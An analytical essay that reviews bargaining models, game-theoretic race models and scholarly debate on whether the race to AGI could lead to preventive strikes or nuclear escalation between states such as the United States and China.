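Powell shows that several kinds of war follow from one general condition. States fight when the shift in power within a single period is larger than what they would save by keeping the peace. In his version, war destroys a share z of the prize, and the condition for preventive war is (δp₂ − p₁)(1 − z) > z.

When power is shifting between two states, the declining state fights if (1 − z)(δp₂ − p₁) > z, where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor, and z is the share of the prize that war would destroy. With δ at 0.9 and z at 0.2, a sudden jump from 0.5 to 1 in the rising state's chances makes the left side 0.32, so the declining state fights. If the same change takes ten periods, in steps of 5 percentage points, δp₂ − p₁ is negative at every step, and concessions in each period can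 keep the peace. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the prize, even the sudden jump would not cause a war.

The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion" that achieves a decade's progress in a year, which would be the kind of shift that leads to war in Powell's model. If military uses of AI instead emerge slowly from commercial products, as one of Delaney's readers expects, the leading state might become just as dominant without its rival ever being better off fighting.

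Powell argues that the gunslingers' problem has the same structure. A state that does not attack gives the other side the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards that side. Fearon doubts that an advantage to striking first often causes war by itself, because even in July 1914 European leaders did not think that one side would always have to attack. He thinks that it makes other causes of war more dangerous by leaving fewer deals that both sides would honour.

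States may also bargain over sources of power, such as territory. Computing power could be another example, because a state that accepted limits on it might be weaker in the next round of talks. Powell describes later work by Fearon in which a state facing such demands concedes step by step and never fights, as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. In that work, war requires a concession that shifts power abruptly. Letting a rival complete a training run that would put it beyond reach might qualify, but accepting an ordinary cut in chip purchases probably would not.

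Powell adds that states might fight even without a shift in power, because deterring a rival forever might cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union could "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A government that expected to spend heavily every year to keep up with a rival's AI might reason similarly.

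A state that already had AGI would also be in relative decline if its rival was about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think the probability of preventive war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Fearon's model partly supports this comparison. Suppose a monopolist's rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now and will have a 50 per cent chance later. If the rival makes the later offers, the monopolist fights at any cost below 8, twice the limit for the state that was behind. If the monopolist makes the later offers, war requires c + 0.9c′ to be below 3.5, and the difference between the two states disappears.

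### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses simple games to model the race itself. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both tend to hurry, even where they would do better by slowing down together. If the risks seem larger than the advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, but they may still race.

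Both countries in Abraham and colleagues' game have the same information, so the race doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. But neither can attack the other, and the loser still gets a positive payoff because it can adopt the winner's AGI. The game therefore helps explain why states race, but not whether a state that expected to lose would fight.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds hostile acts. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the basic game each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated play is surprising. One possible reason, as with the gunslingers, is that later punishment doesn't help a player who has already lost everything. Cooperation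 becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

The results of such games depend heavily on the payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that using nuclear weapons is closer to a stag hunt when both sides can retaliate. A stag hunt has the same form as the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. Leverage matters here, as in Fearon's model, because a state that could no longer retaliate after losing the race would have much less reason to hold back.

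### How much risk a believer would accept

Fearon and Powell give a state the choice between peace and a fight to the finish. A government thinking about a rival's data centre has a less drastic option, a strike that may or may not lead to a major war. It would have reason to strike if

s·b·L > e·W + k

b is the probability the government assigns to the rival becoming dominant without a strike, L is the loss if that happens, and s is the chance that the strike prevents it. e is the risk that the strike starts a major war, W is the loss from that war, and k is the direct harm to the attacker from striking, such as sanctions or lost aircraft.

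Let s be 0.5, L 80, W 100 and k 2. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A government that puts the chance of dominance at 0.1 gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 80, or 4, from striking. Subtracting the direct cost of 2 leaves 2, so it can tolerate a war risk of up to 2 per cent. If it puts the chance at 0.6, the gain is 24 and it can tolerate a risk of up to 22 per cent. If it puts the chance below 0.05, it would not strike even with no risk of war.

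The state that has been struck faces a similar decision about whether to retaliate in a way that could widen the war. Here s is the chance that retaliation stops the attacker from becoming dominant. It is probably lower than before, say 0.3, because bombing the attacker's data centres doesn't rebuild the struck state's. The other numbers stay the same.

| Belief that the rival will dominate | War risk the attacker would accept | War risk the struck state would accept |
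|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 12.4% |

If leaders on both sides hold the stronger belief, each would knowingly accept a risk of major war that a doubter would consider reckless. But the risk they would accept depends on how bad they think a war would be compared with losing the race. If they think a major war would be ten times as bad as the example assumes (W = 1,000), with everything else unchanged, even an attacker with a belief of 0.6 would accept a risk of no more than 2.2 per cent. The limit also falls if a strike is less likely to succeed. With s at 0.2 and W back at 100, the same attacker would accept no more than 7.6 per cent.

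The attacker must also estimate e, which depends partly on what the victim believes. Suppose the risk of war is 5 per cent if the victim's leaders doubt that AGI matters and 30 per cent if they are convinced that it does. An attacker that would accept a risk of up to 22 per cent would strike the doubters but not the believers. If both sides believed the stakes were decisive, and each knew that the other did, this shared belief could therefore prevent some strikes as well as encourage others, and MAIM requires something like this to be true.

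If the attacker could predict the response perfectly, e would be either zero or one, and at one the example never favours a strike, because 24 is far less than 102. More generally, no government that thinks a major war is at least as bad as being dominated would strike if it were certain to cause one. The danger comes from intermediate risks of major war, which exist because nobody can be sure of the other side's resolve or control everything that happens once fighting starts. Similarly, Fearon thinks that in 1914 fear of Russia's growing power did not produce war by itself, but made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

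### What the models leave out

Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a state with two factions, one in power and one out of it, and finds that such a state can end up in a war that neither country as a whole would want. The ruling faction may prefer a large share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what a settlement would save. This is more likely if the state would probably win, war destroys little, holding office is valuable and fighting improves the faction's chances of keeping it. A leader who had promised to win the AI race might see a compromise as the end of their career, even though it would be good for the country. A leader who expected to lose office after a failed strike would instead have a reason for caution that none of the formulas include.

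The models also assume that both sides agree about the odds. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he excludes cases in which analysts interpret the same evidence about a new technology differently. That exclusion is hard to defend for AGI because nobody has seen a war in which one side had it, and p₂ is a guess.

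Officials in the same government also seldom agree on the chance of dominance. Suppose half of a president's advisers put it at 0.6 and the other half at zero. In the example, the average of 0.3 would justify accepting up to a 10 per cent risk of war. But the president may side with one group, which would either raise that limit to 22 per cent or rule out a strike altogether.

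## The case that misreading and entanglement remain the main danger

Before ordering a strike, a president has to guess how close the rival is to AGI, how it would respond, and what it would do with a decisive lead. The evidence would be satellite images, intercepted messages and spies' reports, any of which could mislead. Someone who shares Posen's and Acton's worries can therefore accept that leaders care enormously about AGI and still think misreading is the main danger.

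### The years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes this case in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many cognitive domains, and assumes it is 15 to 30 years away. She thinks the most dangerous time is before it arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but don't know how far their rivals have got or what those rivals would fight over.

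Kreps starts from Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A government that can't tell whether a rival wants a new capability for defence or attack assumes the worst. It may decide that waiting means facing a stronger enemy, which can make an early strike look sensible. Kreps thinks this happened repeatedly between 1945 and 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Governments have even less information about a rival's AI, because nobody can count datasets and proprietary code the way they count missiles.

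She proposes getting through this period faster, with enough openness for the main governments to follow one another's test results and computing power. She also expects AGI to help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a move such as a blockade might look to the other side. She concedes that a state that opens up could lose out to one that stays secret, and that governments might trust flawed simulations too much.

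Uncertainty alone doesn't give governments a reason to attack, though. In many fields they know little about each other's progress and don't consider attacking laboratories. They have to be uncertain about something that matters, and the fear Kreps describes, of facing a stronger rival later, also underlies the argument from stakes. Her remedy of a faster race is also hard to reconcile with Powell's point about sudden shifts in power, since it would leave less time for misjudgment but could make each shift larger.

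Miles Brundage, in the same collection, worries about speed for a similar reason. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a state afraid for its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, "even with incomplete information". He also expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave a much shorter murky period than Kreps assumes.

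Openness may also be hard to achieve. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique of MAIM in the online magazine AI Frontiers, makes the same point as Delaney about hidden algorithms. Its example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which surprised senior American officials partly because it needed much less computing infrastructure than they were used to seeing.

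### How a limited strike could grow

Suppose a leader decides that a 5 per cent risk of major war is worth running and orders a strike on a single data centre. The victim might then move its mobile missiles out of their bases so that they would survive a second attack. This could look like launch preparation in the attacker's satellite images. Meanwhile, the victim's engineers might find old spying software in a military network and mistake it for the start of sabotage, a confusion that Acton warns about. The leader, who intended only one strike, may now feel compelled to order another.

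In April 2024 Israel attacked Iran's embassy in Damascus. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) reports that Israeli officials expected a minor response. Iran instead launched hundreds of missiles and drones. Full-scale war did not follow, partly because Iran had signalled its plans and Israel and its partners were ready to shoot most of them down. But Israel had badly misjudged what would provoke a major attack from an enemy it watches closely.

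Advanced AI could make such crises harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to face huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure, while third parties add their own deception. Hackers might also have secretly broken into the systems of one side's forces, so both sides would enter a confrontation expecting to win.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes manoeuvring hypersonic missiles that could cut the time leaders have to check a warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Under such pressure, people tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and had time to drop them.

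### Three mistakes that go by one name

People use "misperception" for at least three different mistakes. A government can be wrong about the target, for instance by thinking that an attack meant only to destroy a data centre was aimed at its nuclear command. It can be wrong about intentions, and mistake a single limited strike for the start of a campaign to overthrow it. It can also be wrong about capability, for instance by believing that AGI will do something it can't, such as find every submarine in the ocean, or by overestimating how close a rival is to AGI.

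The argument from stakes doesn't require a mistake about the target or purpose of a strike, but beliefs about intentions matter earlier. Patell and Guest suggest that making adversaries more confident that the United States wouldn't trample them might be enough to stop them from starting a preventive war. If Patell and Guest are right, some wars over AGI would result from misjudging American intentions. The best answer is the commitment problem, which remains even if China's leaders read the current president correctly.

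The argument from stakes is weakest on the question of what AGI can do. If AGI can't overturn nuclear deterrence, as Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, then leaders who went to war to stop a rival from getting it would have fought over a danger that didn't exist. If it can, they may have made no mistake. Whether the stakes can cause a war without misperception therefore depends partly on whether AGI can overturn deterrence, which nobody knows yet.

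Such beliefs have often been wrong. Before 1914 many people thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, but four years of trench warfare showed that they favoured the defender. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in bombers and then in missiles, but AI Frontiers' article on nuclear war calls both gaps mythical. Beliefs about AGI are harder to check than beliefs about guns, bombers and missiles were, because there is no AGI to examine.

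Counting mistakes about capability as misperception would stretch the older view well beyond what Posen and Acton had in mind, and nearly every possible war over AGI would then fit it. An attacker can phone the victim to explain that it was aiming at a data centre and has finished, but it cannot settle by phone what a superintelligence would be able to do to submarines.

### Comparing the predictions

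Suppose one nuclear-armed state destroys another's civilian data centre with conventional weapons and openly admits it. What happens next may depend on whether the victim's leaders think AGI will decide who dominates (high stakes) and whether the victim's AI systems share buildings or networks with its nuclear forces (entangled systems).

| Victim's situation | If misreading is the main danger | If stakes alone can drive escalation |
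|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, separate systems | Protests, sanctions or a strike of similar size | The same |
| Low stakes, entangled systems | The victim may fear for its nuclear forces and put them on alert or hit back widely | Limited response, unless the victim misreads the strike |
| High stakes, entangled systems | Serious risk of a wider war, because the victim may see an attack on its nuclear forces | Serious risk, even if the victim knows that its nuclear forces are safe |
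| High stakes, separate systems | Limited response once the victim is sure that the site had no nuclear role | Serious risk of a wider war anyway |

Iran's attacks on data centres in March 2026 come closest to the case of low stakes and separate systems, although Iran was already at war and the Gulf states it hit have no nuclear weapons. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the strikes disrupted banking and payments. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin thought it unclear whether they counted as an escalation. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month (NDTV, *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, 2026), and Iran threatened a list of American technology companies. An episode this limited would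 be expected under both views, so it can't decide between them.

If a war widened when the stakes were low and the systems were entangled, it would confirm the older worry about misreading and entanglement, but people who emphasise stakes don't deny that worry. If the stakes were high and the systems were entangled, a wider war would have two plausible causes, and even historians with access to the archives might struggle to separate them.

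The two views predict different outcomes when the stakes are high but the attacked systems are separate from the victim's nuclear forces. Suppose the victim knows that its nuclear forces are untouched and that the attacker plans nothing further. If misreading is the main danger, the victim would probably settle for a limited response, whereas if the perceived stakes are, it would probably widen the war. No such case has occurred. Those who think misreading is the main danger can also argue that such cases would be rare, because high stakes tend to break down both the separation and the victim's ability to see it.

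### How high stakes make misreading likelier

Separation helps only if both sides can see it. In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia explain why it is hard to see in commercial cloud computing. The big providers don't publish client lists or say where they keep each client's data, and they can move work between regions almost seamlessly. Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and Amazon hosts the US military's Maven Smart System. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it hit were being used for military work.

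The victim would usually know more about its own buildings, but it would still have to guess what the attacker thought was inside. If the attacker believed it was destroying a command system, the strike could be the start of a military campaign, even if the building only ran a shopping website. The victim's government might not know everything the building supported either, since according to RUSI most states don't know in detail which critical services depend on which data centres.

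Nuclear decisions themselves may be easier to keep separate. According to AI Frontiers' article, American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decision-making. This is decent evidence that entanglement isn't everywhere, though it doesn't rule out shared networks for warning or communications. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such limits, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

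Belief in decisive stakes could itself erode the separation. A government that thought AGI would settle who dominates would want to use it in its armed forces early, and would probably station troops around the sites. It would also become more secretive, so rival leaders would know less about its progress when they most wanted to know. According to AI Frontiers' critique of MAIM, rivals would tighten counterespionage and spread false information about their progress, while the spying they need for monitoring looks much like an attempt to steal the technology.

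Policymakers might also read ordinary news as a catastrophe. An AI Frontiers article argues that they seem to see AI as all or nothing, so that any lead by a rival looks like total defeat. When DeepSeek released R1, American commentators immediately called it a "Sputnik moment". But a country can trail a rival without being defeated. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 and Germany launched 17, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against America's 3,700.

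High stakes also lower the amount of evidence leaders need before they act. Suppose a leader sees signs that a rival is about to attack. If ignoring a real threat would be as bad as acting on a false alarm, the leader should act only if the threat is more likely than not to be real. If ignoring it would be nine times as bad, a 10 per cent chance is enough. If the leader first put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent, and the signs are ten times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when it isn't, the chance rises to about 17 per cent. A leader who considers the two errors equally bad would then wait, while one who considers ignoring a real threat nine times as bad would act, even though the alarm is probably false.

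If each side expects the other to reason like this, each has a reason to strike first because it fears the other will. The 2025 critique of MAIM calls this a "preemptive spiral".

The example fits neither view neatly, because the leader didn't misread the evidence. He knew the alarm was probably false but acted because he thought ignoring a real one would be too dangerous. Better information or lower stakes would have stopped him. If most dangerous crises are like this, the older worry about misreading and entanglement remains important even among leaders who are convinced that AGI is decisive, though the stakes make them more willing to act on doubtful evidence.

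### Are wars ever accidents?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth to the twentieth century and found it hard to identify a single accidental one. Matt Pottinger and Matthew Turpin apply this finding to Taiwan in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024). They point out that an American plane mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and that a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died both times, but neither incident came close to causing a war. They think Beijing might use a mishap as a pretext for war, but only if it had already decided to fight.

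Hal Brands makes a similar point about the Six-Day War of 1967, which some accounts treat as inadvertent. He argues that Egypt's leaders could see the danger when they sent forces into Sinai and blockaded Israel's Red Sea port. Brands cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it. Lin-Greenberg also thinks that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and notes that American leaders held back in 1962 when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba, apparently without Moscow's approval.

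Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University argues that a "war of chance", which starts with a miscalculation, is the most likely kind of war over Taiwan, according to StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait*. He thinks policy can deter a planned invasion but can't remove this risk. His disagreement with Pottinger and Turpin is partly about terms. If China attacked after a collision at sea, Wuthnow could call it a war of chance, while they would say Beijing had chosen to fight.

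Blainey's finding is good evidence that a strike on a data centre would not start a war nobody had ordered. It is much weaker evidence about how far a war would spread once it had begun, which was Posen's question. Blainey wrote that "What is often unintended is the length and bloodiness of the war." China deliberately entered the Korean War, but its entry surprised Washington.

Blainey also thought that leaders usually go to war because they are too optimistic. In 1914 some German commanders expected to defeat France within four to six weeks, most British ministers expected a decisive German defeat within months, and the Russian war minister expected to beat Germany just as quickly. They all chose war, and they were badly wrong. His work therefore counts against the idea that wars start by accident but supports the view that false beliefs cause them. An attacker that was sure it could destroy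 a rival's AI programme in one night, with little retaliation, would fit his pattern.

The record of restraint may also be less reassuring for AGI than it looks. The leaders who held back in 1962 feared that retaliation could lead to nuclear war, and they could wait because a day's delay did them little harm. A president who believed that a rival was a week away from superintelligence would fear nuclear war just as much, but might think that waiting was the greater risk.

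## The case that nuclear deterrence would hold even among believers

Several scholars think that a president who believed AGI would decide everything would still hold off on attacking a nuclear-armed rival. Some argue that a country with a well-hidden nuclear arsenal would survive losing the AGI race, so the president has less to fear than he thinks. Others argue that leaders would be too cautious to attack a nuclear power even if they expected AGI to be decisive. The first argument could be true without leaders knowing it, and then only their caution would prevent an attack.

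### Why losing the race might be survivable

James Fearon, whose 1995 model shows when a declining state would attack, makes the fullest case about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" loosely to mean anything from current models to superintelligence, so his conclusions also cover the most ambitious predictions.

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small country's safety depended on its forces and economy, or on a powerful ally. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Kim Jong Un has kept them despite American superiority in almost every kind of weapon.

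Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is. Even a country with superb drone swarms would not dare to march on a nuclear rival's capital.

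Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace take a similar view in a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026). Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything its leaders would risk nuclear war for.

Even if deterrence holds, the loser of the race could still lose a good deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They expect that a state with AGI could win proxy wars with impunity. If the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the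 South China Sea.

Fearon's conclusion is most reassuring to leaders whose main fear is invasion or the overthrow of their government. He expects AGI to help its owner take territory that a nuclear rival does not regard as vital. He also lists Taiwan among the issues that states care about intensely. Chinese leaders who thought an American lead in AGI would put Taiwan permanently out of reach might find that intolerable, even if they were sure nobody would attack Beijing.

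### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. According to Goldstein and Salib, he thinks superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

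Fearon thinks AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either a first strike that removed any real chance of retaliation or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Winter-Levy thinks submarines would be the hardest to find, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might track them better by combining data from thousands of sensors, but the submarines' owners could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

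Mobile launchers are probably easier to find. Governments have many images of them, some from public parades, and AI could use these to search satellite pictures far faster than human analysts. Lalwani argues that the defender could counter this cheaply by stretching netting over roads, building decoys and moving the launchers at night or under cloud.

Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons is hard even for an attacker that is very likely to destroy any one of them. Suppose the weapons are hidden on 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent for each launcher, that rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves about a 10 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives to retaliate. In reality the chances would not be independent,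 because a breakthrough in sensing might expose every submarine, or a software fault might make the whole attack fail.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) goes further than Fearon, who draws on Geist's work. Sensor fusion merges many sensors' data into one reliable picture, and Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science rule out the kind that a disarming strike would need. On this view, a better computer can't overcome the lack of information and the complexity of the problem. Defenders could also make the problem harder by adding decoys. Computer science results of this kind usually concern guaranteed solutions, so an AI might still come close in a particular case, but that would be of little use to an attacker who needed to destroy every submarine.

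Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys cost less than the interceptors that defenders would waste on them. A state facing an excellent missile shield could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's country, much as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI ever made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

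Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. The attack might not have to disable the networks permanently, only delay a response while the attacker hunted down the remaining launchers and submarines. Fearon proposes isolating these systems much more thoroughly from outside networks. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders cannot give the order. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. Delaney considers another speculative method, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to block missile launches, and expects that dozens of warheads might survive it.

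These arguments are strongest when the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a state's weapons could really be vulnerable for a time. He adds that a rival might not notice when the United States started using AI to process intelligence, and so might not know it needed to respond. Fearon replies that new weapons need factories, production processes and thousands of human decisions, all of which slow the attacker down. That seems right for drone swarms and missile shields, but it is less convincing for software that finds launchers in satellite images the attacker already has.

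The defender's response could also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib think frightened governments might allow more people to launch nuclear weapons, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile. Such measures could preserve deterrence, but at a much higher risk of accidental war.

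### Why a leader with a first-strike option might not use it

Even if AI gave one state a good chance of disarming its rival, the state's leaders would still have to trust that the attack would work. Nobody can rehearse a first strike or a cyberattack against the real target, and a trial intrusion into a nuclear network could itself start a war.

Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might doubt the system, or believe it and still not want to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on its findings. Even destroying 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would not be much comfort, because 30 would remain.

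This reason for caution doesn't depend on whether AGI could really do the job. A leader can be wrong about what AI can do and still notice that nobody has tested the plan. But the reason weakens as people come to trust AI. A government that had watched a system make correct predictions for years, in war as well as in business, might also trust its forecast of how a nuclear strike would go.

Fearon guesses that better prospects for a first strike would seldom lead to a planned attack, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. He also thinks AI-enabled hacking might make leaders more cautious, since a general who suspects the enemy has broken into his systems can't be sure a complicated operation will work. Rendall and colleagues expect hacking to make both sides overconfident instead.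 Both effects seem possible, and which one dominates probably depends on whether leaders think more about the networks they have broken into or the ones they have failed to protect.

### Burdette and Demelash's estimate

Burdette and Demelash leave the technical argument aside. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask how governments would respond. According to the excerpts in Import AI, a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, their framework has four main variables:

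- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well each available means of prevention would work;
- what each would cost;
- how far leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, whether it takes the form of war or of excessive demands.

Preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that would leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and thinks that force would halt its decline without unacceptable losses. The belief that AGI is decisive helps meet the first condition but not the second. Chinese leaders could be convinced that an American AGI would be a disaster and still not attack, because they thought that the United States would rebuild its data centres within a year or that a strike would bring nuclear war.

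Burdette and Demelash apply this framework to three scenarios in which preventive pressures might lead to war, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They say a preventive attack is more likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to develop and adopt AGI. These expectations fit Powell's condition for war, in which a power shift matters most when it is sudden, and are fairly close to the views of the people most excited about AGI.

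This judges the probability to be low in general, but leaves open how low it would be among leaders who held all of those beliefs. Clark concludes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that if belief in powerful AI makes attacks more likely, experts may add to the danger by telling policymakers how much such AI could change the world, but would leave them unprepared by keeping quiet.

Fearon's 1995 model gave some support to Burdette and Demelash's other finding, that states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. There may also be practical reasons for this difference. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast with the forces it already has, while a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do and may have new weapons. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1945. Winter-Levy attributes this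 partly to ethical and political constraints, including doubts about whether the public would tolerate such an attack.

The working paper compares the two motives as causes of preventive war, but the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares them as causes of preventive attacks, which could include actions that never become wars. Sabotage could therefore be more likely than war, even if war is unlikely.

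Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives further reasons China might hold back. Its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. In both cases an attack would be pointless or would disrupt the spying China relied on. Mueller adds that wars between states are rare and leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well for AI than for other disputes, "unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous".

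### When leaders fear something that can't happen

That exception matters because Fearon's reasoning can calm only the leaders who accept it. Others might still attack out of the fear of being disarmed that Mueller and Brundage describe, even if AGI could never disarm them. Mueller compares Chinese leaders who expect to lose the race decisively with Japan's leaders in 1941, whose desperation led them into a disastrous war. Brundage adds that governments learned to live with nuclear weapons through years of diplomacy and contact between armed forces, and that they might not have as long to adapt to AI.

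Fearon complains that some writers credit AGI with any power that the laws of physics allow, which leaves no defence to discuss. If that premise were true, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. He means this as a criticism of the premise, but a government that accepted the premise might reason the same way.

There is a little evidence that such beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, and participants in an exercise don't have to live with the results,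 but the difference was in the direction Mueller and Brundage would expect.

False beliefs about AGI do not remove deterrence, because the weapons that deter leaders today already exist. Suppose Chinese leaders wrongly believe that an American AGI will be able to disarm China in two years. American missiles could still destroy Chinese cities today, so an open missile attack on the United States would be as dangerous for them as it was before anyone had heard of AGI. This argument holds for almost any mistake about future technology, as long as leaders are right about the present.

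Fearon's argument that a nuclear state can safely lose the race does not hold up as well here. The Chinese leaders in this example think their own deterrent will soon stop working, so North Korea's success in resisting pressure would give them little reassurance. They would be comparing a terrible war now with what they believed would be permanent defeat later. They could still decide to wait, since two years is a long time and the forecast might be wrong, but deterrence would depend entirely on their fear of retaliation.

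Fearon's picture of an auction suggests a further problem, because in it nuclear war becomes more likely the more states care about what is at issue. If both governments believe that AGI will decide who dominates, both will be willing to bid high, and neither can count on the other to drop out. China might put its nuclear forces on alert and demand that the United States halt a training run, expecting Washington to give way because it thinks the stakes are higher for China. Washington might refuse because it thinks the stakes are higher for the United States and expects China to give way. This could happen even if neither wanted a war and neither doubted that the other could retaliate.

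A false belief that one's own side is safe would be even more dangerous. A leader who trusts an AI system to deliver a perfect first strike would no longer fear retaliation. If Fearon is right, retaliation would still come, but too late to deter the attack. The case that deterrence would hold therefore depends here on leaders continuing to distrust untested capabilities.

### Attacks too small to deter

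Nuclear weapons are much less useful for deterring sabotage. Mueller thinks American and Chinese arsenals strongly discourage large attacks, partly because crippling the extensive American AI industry would take more than a few small physical strikes. But he is sure there is some threshold below which an attack would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. The attacker can't know exactly where it is, and the victim may not know either.

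Threatening to retaliate in kind may not work. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticises MAIM, and Mueller cites it when he compares such an exchange to chess. A state losing the race might gladly give up its own rook for its opponent's queen.

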